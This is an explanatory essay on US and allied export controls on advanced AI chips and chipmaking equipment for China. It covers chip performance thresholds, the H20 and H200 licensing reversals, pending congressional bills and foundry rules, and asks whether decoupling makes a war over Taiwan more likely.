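# US export controls on advanced AI chips to China, and whether decoupling would lead to war

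## AI chips, process nodes and who makes what

The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models, and of the machines that make them. The present system dates from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued two rules. BIS justified them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) by saying that China uses such chips to build advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. The Netherlands and Japan later imposed similar limits on chipmaking machines, and since November 2026 US rules have also covered large amounts of computing that Chinese companies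 rent abroad.

Critics fear that these restrictions make a war over Taiwan more likely. Beijing claims the island as its territory, and factories there make most of the world's leading-edge chips. In *Chips and China*, a Stratechery essay from late October 2022, the analyst Ben Thompson argued that China had good reason to leave those factories unharmed while it needed their chips, and that cutting off the supply weakens that reason. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) make a related argument that controls drive China to build up its own suppliers, after which China would lose less from a war. The strength of these arguments depends first on which hardware China can neither make nor buy elsewhere.

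### Training and running a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To produce text, a computer multiplies grids of numbers representing the input by grids of parameters, layer after layer. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, while an AI chip does thousands of these multiplications at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type first developed for video games. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the GPU's share of AI-chip revenue at roughly 80%, most of it Nvidia's.

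Training sets a model's parameters. The model predicts the next fragment of a text (a token), the computer measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. For Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The largest training run known by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, as estimated by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 on 16-bit numbers, would need some 16,000 years to complete the Grok 4 run. A hundred thousand such chips at full speed would need 58 days. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch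 AI (2026).

Running a model, which engineers call inference, uses its parameters to answer requests without changing them. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) points out that training takes weeks while users expect an answer within seconds, and it divides inference into two phases. First the chip processes the whole request at once, which resembles training and keeps its arithmetic units busy. Then it generates the answer one token at a time, fetching the parameters from memory again for each one, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data.

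Producing even one answer can require several chips, because a large model does not fit on a single one. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 350 gigabytes, and Nvidia's H200 holds 141. Storing that model would take three H200s, and storing a model with a trillion parameters, a size the largest systems reportedly reach, would take fifteen. Using fewer bits per parameter lowers the count, but the system must also keep a running record of each conversation, which for Llama 3 at 128,000 tokens takes another 43 gigabytes. Serving millions of users therefore requires many chips in addition to those used for training. A country short of chips trains fewer or smaller models and serves fewer people with the models it has.

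### What a process node is

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named with a length such as 14 or 7 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). *The Node Is Nonsense* (Moore, 2020) explains that until the mid-1990s this number matched two real dimensions: the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off, and half the spacing between neighbouring metal wires. Each generation made both about 30% smaller, which fitted twice as many transistors into the same area, since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.49. The two dimensions later diverged, and the number no longer matched both. Chips of the 130 nm generation had 70 nm gates, while Intel's 22 nm chips of 2011 had 26 nm gates and a half-spacing of 40 nm. Companies also number their generations differently, so Intel's 10 nm process is close to TSMC's 7 nm.

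Transistors also changed shape in these years. In a flat, or planar, transistor, the gate lies on top of the channel that carries the current. As channels became shorter, the gate controlled the current less well, and some leaked through even when the transistor was off. Engineers solved this by standing the channel up like a fin and folding the gate over it on three sides, a design called FinFET. Intel adopted it at 22 nm, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and many others, did so at 16 nm. For logic chips, the kind that calculate, BIS set US chipmaking controls to start with non-planar transistors of the 16/14 nm generation. That generation and all later ones are the advanced nodes. At 2 nm, which TSMC has produced in volume since 2025, the gate surrounds the channel completely.

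A later node gives more computing per square millimetre because more transistors, and so more multiplying circuits, fit on the chip. This matters especially for AI chips because the largest processors already fill the area that a lithography machine can expose at once. A later node also gives more computing per watt because its transistors use less energy each time they charge and discharge. That energy is proportional to the transistor's capacitance and to the square of the voltage. Smaller parts have less capacitance, and a transistor whose gate controls the channel better can run at a lower voltage. Cutting the voltage alone by 20% saves 36% of the energy.

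The table gives the published gains at TSMC. The first row comes from Semiconductor Digest's *TSMC’s Integrated 16nm FinFET Technology Platform*, and the rest come from TSMC. A designer can get the full speed gain or the full power saving, but not both in full.

| Change of node | Gain in speed | Or saving in power | Transistor density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm (planar) to 16 nm (FinFET) | 35% | 55% | 2 times |
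| 16 nm to 7 nm | up to 30% | 55% | 3 times |
| 5 nm to 3 nm (N3E) | about 20% | over 30% | about 1.6 times |
| 3 nm (N3E) to 2 nm (N2P) | about 18% | about 36% | about 1.2 times |

Two successive 55% cuts in power leave about a fifth of the original, so on these figures a 7 nm chip could match the speed of a 28 nm chip with a fifth of the electricity and a sixth of the area. These are a manufacturer's figures for its own products, and a finished AI chip will not gain as much because it also uses energy to move data. A company that restrictions cut off from the latest node can make up for much of the loss by using more chips, but it then needs more silicon, more electricity and more wiring between the chips.

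### From design to data centre

Many countries contribute to a single AI chip such as Nvidia's H200. Nvidia designs the chip in the United States, and its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software. The leading suppliers of that software are the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and Germany's Siemens. Nvidia owns no factory. It started in 1993 with $20 million, far too little to build one, but it didn't need one because TSMC had been operating since 1987 purely as a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. China also has capable chip designers, above all Huawei, whose Ascend processors are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's.

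The factory prints the design onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, by lithography. Light passes through or bounces off a patterned mask and marks a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then etch the pattern into the material beneath. Finer lines require shorter wavelengths of light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use light of 193 nm, and the best of them put a layer of liquid between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. To draw lines far thinner than the wavelength, a factory splits one pattern into several and exposes the wafer two, three or four times. Each extra exposure adds cost and a chance of misalignment, so each wafer yields fewer working chips. Intel relied on this method for its 10 nm generation and failed to ship the chips for years.

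Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm and need fewer exposures than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning them into a plasma that emits the light, and a series of extremely smooth mirrors guides the light to the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. It depends on more than 800 suppliers, including the German companies TRUMPF for lasers and Zeiss for optics. ASML also leads in DUV machines, where it competes with Japan's Nikon. TSMC first used EUV in volume in a variant of its 7 nm process and relied on it for the critical layers at 5 nm. DUV can also reach 7 nm. The Chinese foundry SMIC had made 7 nm chips with ASML's DUV machines by 2022, though Thompson thought that few of the chips on each wafer worked.

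TSMC makes the H200's processor on a version of its 5 nm process family. Taiwan's position is strongest at this step. TSMC accounts for about 90% of world production at 3 to 5 nm, according to Epoch AI. The processor leaves the production line about four months before the finished chip ships. Japan supplies many of the speciality chemicals. SMIC is TSMC's nearest Chinese counterpart.

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI chips comes mostly from South Korea. It consists of stacks of up to sixteen memory chips connected by vertical wires, and several stacks sit right beside the processor so that it can read data quickly. Llama 3's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and to generate a single answer, the chip has to read all of them for each token. An ordinary DDR5 memory module moves 51 gigabytes a second, so it would need almost three seconds per token. Eight stacks of HBM3E, the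 number that Ma and Patterson list for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, together move about 10,000 gigabytes a second and could support about 70 tokens a second. Systems that serve many users at once share each read among them, but memory speed still limits how fast each answer can be generated.

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. It accounted for about two-thirds of the component cost of leading US-designed AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and all three suppliers had effectively sold out. CXMT leads China's effort to produce its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

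Packaging joins the processor and memory. TSMC places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far denser connections than a conventional package. This step is also done largely in Taiwan, and for a time it limited the whole industry's output. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon bought over 90% of the world's HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its most advanced logic production, so memory and packaging, rather than transistor-making, limited production that year. China would therefore need advanced memory and packaging as well as a foundry able to make good processors.

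Finally, thousands of finished chips go into a data centre, which links them into one system and supplies power and cooling. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was one that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, drew about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Pham and Scholten cite an estimate that 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power is in the United States and about 15% is in China, though the Federal Reserve has described this estimate as uncertain. A chip's user may also not be its owner, since a customer in one country can rent chips in another.

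### Licences

An export licence is a government's permission to sell specific goods, in a specific quantity, to a particular buyer for a particular use. To export a chip on the US control list, the seller applies to BIS, describing the chip and its technical performance, the buyer and the intended use. According to the National Law Review, BIS then consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the intelligence agencies. Sales can still go ahead under a licence requirement, depending on how willing officials are to approve them.

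Under a "presumption of denial", US officials refuse an export license unless the applicant gives them a good reason to grant it. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh the risks of each sale with no default answer. The 2022 rules applied both standards to machines for advanced chip factories in China. The machines faced a presumption of denial if a Chinese company owned the factory, and case-by-case review if a multinational did.

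A presumption of denial leaves some room for approval. According to *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, a committee of the US House of Representatives urged the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to define the standard as refusal "in essentially every instance", which would have been pointless if BIS already read it that way. But the standard discourages sellers from applying. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, and officials expected that change alone to bring 100 more applications a year. The change did not promise approvals, and it came with conditions on supply, security and testing.

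### Chip limits, de-risking and decoupling

People arguing about war often conflate three policies that differ greatly in scale. The narrowest limits a class of chips, as the 2022 rules did. Those rules covered the most powerful processors and the means of making them, but left the trade in older chips largely alone. Chinese factories kept buying American machines to make these older chips, at a time when China provided around a third of most equipment makers' revenue.

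De-risking means reducing dependence on a rival for selected goods while other trade continues. The CHIPS Act of 2022, which provides over $50 billion for chip factories and research in the United States, is a slightly indirect example, because the United States depends on Taiwan for chips and China could cut off that supply. Decoupling means deliberately ending most trade, investment and technology ties between two economies. Thompson's example is the Cold War, when the American and Soviet blocs kept their trade and technology separate.

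An argument against one of these policies is not necessarily an argument against the others. Pham and Scholten call full decoupling dangerous, yet they accept narrow controls on technology with direct military uses and welcome a TSMC factory in Arizona, which spreads the risk while the countries involved still depend on one another. They worry that one policy could lead to the next. If broad chip controls lead China to replace every foreign supplier, and the US tries to bring the whole supply chain home, the two countries could end up separated in this industry without either having chosen to decouple.

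## US limits on selling finished AI chips to China

Since 2022 the US government has tightened its limits on selling finished AI chips to China and then loosened them, and Congress is now close to tightening them again. Throughout, whether a Chinese company could buy a chip has depended largely on a few figures on its data sheet. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just below the limits.

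### How BIS measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). The basic step in an AI chip's work is to multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. TPP counts how many of these steps the chip can do and weights them by the length of the numbers in bits:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

Data sheets count each step as two operations, so one can multiply the listed speed directly by the bit length. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 is about 15,800. It runs at half the speed on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same result. If the results differ, BIS uses the highest. Nvidia's brochures often list speeds twice as high, which a chip reaches only when half of the numbers are zeros and it can skip them. BIS does not count those higher speeds.

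BIS's other measure relates this power to the size of the processor:

Performance density = TPP ÷ processor area in square millimetres

Only silicon with non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older node. The table applies both formulas to three Nvidia chips, the H20 (a weaker chip made for China), the H200, and the B200 (from the later Blackwell generation). The B200's area is approximate.

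| Chip | Trillion operations a second (8-bit) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 1,600 | 22.5 |

### The 2022 and 2023 thresholds

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2020, narrowly met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Link speed mattered because large training runs use thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

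Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by lowering only one of the two figures. It sold China the A800 and the H800, which matched the computing speed of the A100 and the newer H100 respectively, but whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit, but it needed no licence because its links were below the other limit.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed criterion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its Chinese models around it. A TPP of 4,800 now triggered the licence requirement by itself, which caught both the A800 and the H800. But a limit on TPP alone could still have been avoided. Nvidia could have cut the H100's design into quarters and sold each as a separate chip with a TPP of about 3,960, and a buyer could have wired four of them together. The law firm Squire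 Patton Boggs (2023) quotes BIS's concern about buyers "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller" chips. Performance density addresses this because a quarter of the chip has a quarter of the TPP on a quarter of the area, so its density is still 19.4.

Export Compliance Daily gives the thresholds in two legal categories. Combined, they work as follows for chips designed or marketed for data centres.

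| TPP | Performance density at which controls begin |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 |
| under 1,600 | no control |

Other chips, such as those for gaming, are controlled only at a TPP of 4,800 or more. BIS let sellers of some less sensitive products give it advance notice instead of applying for a licence.

These limits leave little room for a powerful chip. To reach a TPP of 2,400 with a density below 1.6, a processor would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, far more than a lithography machine can expose at once. A chip with a single processor therefore has to keep its TPP under 2,400. Nvidia designed the H20 for the new limits. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 met both of them, and its TPP was almost 99% of the permitted maximum.

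The H20 was better than its TPP suggests, so the 2023 thresholds limited China's training much more than its ability to run models. Because BIS no longer counted link speed, Nvidia gave the H20 the same 900 gigabytes a second as the H100. Its memory moves 4,000 gigabytes a second, against 4,800 for the H200. The H20 therefore has 83% of the H200's memory speed but only 15% of its arithmetic speed, which is a severe handicap in training. Generating an answer, however, depends mostly on memory speed. With Llama 3's 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, memory speed would allow an H20 about 57 tokens a second for a single user and an H200 about 69.

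### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration closed this gap by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or link speeds. Nvidia had stock for Chinese customers that it could not easily sell elsewhere, and it took a $4.5 billion charge. The administration reversed course in July and allowed the sales (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Lawfare).

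In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to a new kind of arrangement, under which they would give the US government 15% of their revenue from chips sold to China under these licences. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids fees for considering a licence application. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials had not put the arrangement into a regulation. By then Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying the H20.

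Khawam sees these reversals as a break with the older US position that national security controls are not negotiable. The administration was now using them as a tool of trade policy. On 8 December 2025, President Trump went further by announcing that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put that decision into a rule on 15 January 2026. Chips qualify for case-by-case review if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS names two chips as examples. The H200 is well within both limits, while AMD's MI325X narrowly meets them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Chips must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so companies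 cannot design new ones to fit the limits.

The next table shows how BIS would treat each chip under the successive rules. The H200 and B200 did not exist when the 2022 rule came out.

| Chip | October 2022 | October 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | no licence needed | no licence needed | below both limits, but has needed a licence since April 2025 |
| H200 | presumption of denial | presumption of denial | case-by-case review |
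| B200 | presumption of denial | presumption of denial | presumption of denial |

Under case-by-case review, a company's total shipments of a chip model such as the H200 to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The company must also certify that the exports will not delay any American order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise be used to make similar or better chips for American users.

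Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and hold no financial interest in the deal. It may test a sample of each batch.

The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep out military users and others barred by US law, including those who would only rent the chips over a network. The application must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls these rules on remote users a significant departure, because BIS had long held that renting out computing is not in itself an export.

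The government's share of the proceeds also rose to 25%, and it now takes the form of an import tariff. On 14 January the White House imposed a 25% tariff on imported chips in the same performance class. It exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that are re-exported. TSMC makes the H200's processors in Taiwan, but H200s for China have to pass through the United States because they must be tested there and the new policy covers only exports from there. H200s shipped to China directly from a third country still face a presumption of denial. A tariff on imports is easier to reconcile with the Constitution than a charge on exports, though Khawam notes that critics have questioned its legality too.

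### The dispute over the H200

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump spoke of jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a strategic argument. Khawam summarises it as saying that if Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, they buy from Huawei and its Chinese competitor Cambricon, which use the revenue to improve. On this view, Washington keeps some leverage over Chinese AI if it runs on American hardware. A similar worry had already appeared in the public comments on the 2022 rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) published with its replies. In those comments, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's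 warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap.

Critics object first to the quantity. Khawam estimates that the 50% cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so that many chips would have more computing power than the largest data centre Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. At full speed, 900,000 of them could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under a week. The chips would actually go to many companies, which would use a good part of them to serve customers, but even a fraction would be enough for a very large training run.

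The other objection is that nobody can enforce the conditions. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, point out that a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China, and that the most likely buyers have documented ties to the Chinese military. The US Defense Department lists Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, as a Chinese military company. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, concludes that no policy of selling AI chips to China can be both permissive and safe, and he would ban the sales altogether.

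Sacks assumes that a Chinese company that cannot get an H200 will buy a Chinese chip instead, and much of this dispute depends on whether he is right. Chinese companies wanted millions of H200s, according to Khawam, while Chinese factories were on course to make the equivalent of fewer than half a million. In such a shortage, Huawei can sell every chip it makes, so an imported chip mostly adds to China's computing power rather than displacing a Huawei chip. The critics therefore have the stronger argument for 2026. Sacks's argument is stronger for later years, if Chinese output catches up with demand, but it also requires Beijing to let American chips compete freely. Beijing has instead reportedly made companies buy domestic chips alongside imported ones.

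Both sides of the debate include companies with a financial interest. Nvidia and AMD earn revenue from the sales. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and his company competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the quantity that had alarmed the critics.

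Nvidia could afford to stop selling H200 chips to China. An article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國* (黃, 2026), put the Chinese sales at about 2.1% of the quarter's revenue. Nvidia left sales to China's data centres out of its forecast for the next quarter and still expected total revenue to grow by 12%, to about $130 billion.

The timing suggests that Nvidia stopped the sales out of political caution. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 licences, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The board set up a committee to oversee export controls and trade risks. This evidence does not establish the cause, and weak Chinese orders could also have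 contributed.

The halt matters for the argument about war because it shows that China's supply of American chips does not depend only on US law. US policy on the H200 was looser in November 2026 than it had been a year earlier, yet Nvidia was sending none to China. A theory that China becomes more dangerous when it loses access to American chips has to account for losses that Washington did not order and might not be able to reverse by changing a rule.

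### The AI Overwatch Act

The president and the Commerce Department have so far set licensing policy for AI chips. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a role. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025, days after Trump's announcement on the H200. His first draft covered every chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The committee approved a revised version on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2.

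That version treated chips of the H200's class much as US law treats major weapons. The Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before it approved a licence for China, and Congress could use that time to pass a resolution blocking the sale. The president could veto the resolution, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. Arms sales have worked this way since the 1970s. Khawam reports that members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions since then and that none has stopped a sale. Notification does make a sale public and delay it, and for weapons the State Department usually settles objections with senior members of the committees before it gives formal notice.

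The committee's version required the Commerce Department to refuse every licence for chips more powerful than the H200, including the best of the Blackwell generation. It extended the ban to chips that first came on the market after 1 January 2026 and met even the lower, H200-class threshold for processing power or density. This would have ended the practice of designing chips to fall just under the limit, which produced the A800, the H800 and the H20, because a new chip just under the top limit would still be illegal to sell to China. The bill would also have cancelled existing licences.

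Sacks opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, replying "Correct" to a social media post that called it an attack on the president's authority. By July, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had put a version into the Senate's annual defence bill, was instead describing it as a way to write Trump's own restrictions into law. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), his version would prohibit sales of the most advanced chips for 18 months. For less advanced AI chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access. The department could not issue blanket approvals.

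Congress passes a defence bill every year, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not pass on their own. This does not always work. The GAIN AI Act would have given American customers priority for chips, but in 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop it from that year's bill. The 2026 bill ran into trouble for reasons unrelated to chips. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in July over the war in Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

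Support for the chip measures grew in the autumn. In early December lawmakers questioned Huang, whom Nvidia had by then rehired, about the company's compliance with export controls. They also asked about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US prosecutors are investigating over the smuggling of Nvidia products. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China has denied. Huang denied sharing sensitive information, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had cleared the AI Overwatch Act for inclusion in the final bill before he led the public hearing with Huang. He also cleared the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking machines, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*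 (2026).

The House leadership's text of the defense bill, released on 8 December 2026, would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to McGuire, who has read it. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it that week. As of 9 December, it had not become law and still needed approval from the Senate and the president.

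That would change little at first, because Blackwell chips already face a presumption of denial and the administration has not approved any for China. But the Commerce Department can revise that presumption, as it did for the H200 in January. If the bill became law in December, the president could not make the same concession on Blackwell, for example in a trade deal with Beijing, until about mid-2028.

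## US and allied limits on making chips at 16/14 nanometres and below

A ban on selling finished chips to China would achieve little if Chinese companies could get equally good chips made to their own designs. Huawei could send its Ascend design to a foreign foundry such as TSMC, or SMIC could make it in China with imported machines. Limits on Nvidia's sales would prevent neither, so Washington has added controls on foundries, chipmaking machines and memory. Many of the main companies in these industries, including TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix, are foreign, and much of the law is about extending US controls to them.

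### How Huawei lost TSMC

The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send US-controlled goods without a licence. BIS added Huawei in May 2019, but Huawei could still get chips made in Taiwan. The listing generally covered a foreign-made product only if controlled American content made up more than 25% of its value, and TSMC concluded that its chips were below that level. TSMC kept supplying Huawei, which provided about a seventh of its revenue that year.

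In May 2020 BIS closed this gap with a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, however little American content they contain. The May version covered chips that Huawei designed and a foundry made with American machines. Huawei could still buy other companies' standard chips, so in August BIS extended the rule to nearly any chip made with such machines and destined for Huawei. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after May and stopped shipping in mid-September, when the grace period ended. Samsung could not replace TSMC, because every advanced foundry uses machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

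Foreign companies obey the rule because they depend on American suppliers. If one broke the rule, the United States could cut it off from American technology, fine it or seize its assets, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

BIS has since used the same method against other Chinese chip designers. In October 2023 it listed two of them and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all, and foundries now need a licence to supply them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024 it added 140 organisations to the list, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

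A listed company can get around the controls by buying through a company that BIS has not listed. In September 2025 BIS extended the controls to affiliates of listed companies, but it suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### Machines, staff and memory

Cutting Huawei off from TSMC made SMIC more important. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 and restricted mainly the equipment needed for 10 nm and below. The October 2022 rule went further by covering every factory in China that made certain kinds of chip, whoever owned it:

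- logic chips with non-planar transistors, or at 16/14 nm or below
- DRAM, the working memory from which companies build HBM, at 18 nm or below
- NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers of memory cells

A supplier that knows its goods are going to such a factory needs a licence for anything under US jurisdiction, including ordinary spare parts. In December 2024 BIS replaced the 18 nm test for DRAM with measures of cell size and memory density.

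The 2022 rule also requires American citizens, permanent residents and companies to have a licence to help these factories develop or make such chips, even if the work involves no American goods. Within days ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

BIS tightened the terms for SMIC in December 2024. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) reports that the presumption of denial now applies to everything under US export control except goods for SMIC's factories that use 200 mm wafers, an older size. BIS reviews applications for those goods case by case.

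In December 2024 BIS also restricted the HBM that Chinese AI processors need. The limit is 2 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per square millimetre of the memory stack's area. A stack of HBM3E moves about 1,250 gigabytes a second and covers roughly 120 square millimetres, which puts it at about five times the limit. BIS said every type of HBM then in production exceeded the limit, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). A foreign direct product rule applies the limit to SK Hynix and Samsung as well as to Micron.

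The restriction on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) covers stacks sold separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged HBM with a processor, the processor's performance determines whether the product needs a licence. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20, which contains HBM, in China until April 2025, while Huawei could not buy HBM for its Ascend chips.

### The foundry rule

In late 2024 a Chinese company could still order an advanced chip from TSMC if the company was not on the Entity List and the chip was below the performance limits, but TSMC had to take the customer's word for the chip's performance. In October 2024 it emerged that processors TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

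BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why foundries could not check whether a chip exceeded the performance limits. A customer could misstate the chip's performance, and the contract might forbid the foundry to examine the design file, which would not always show the performance anyway. Another company could also later package the chip into a more powerful product. Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits.

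The January 2025 rule replaced trust in the customer with a presumption that a foundry can test using facts it knows or can check:

1. The foundry starts with the manufacturing process. If a logic chip has non-planar transistors or comes from the 16/14 nm generation or a later one, BIS presumes that it is a restricted AI chip for data centres. An older planar chip is outside the rule.
2. The presumption falls away if the designer is on BIS's approved list, or qualifies as an "authorised" designer, and attests that the chip is below the performance limits.
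3. For any other designer, the presumption falls away if the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry must have packaged the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or an approved packaging company must confirm the count.
4. If none of this applies, the foundry must treat the chip as restricted, whatever the designer says about it.

The approved list started with 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a partner country and have no parent company in China. It must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter. This status was meant to cover companies until they gained approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) lets companies keep the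 status until 31 December 2026 without applying for approval. After that date, it lasts only 180 days from when a company applies.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot qualify by either route, because BIS believes they may come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. Until November 2026, they could still use the transistor count. The limit of 30 billion transistors is well below the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 but high enough for many phone and car processors.

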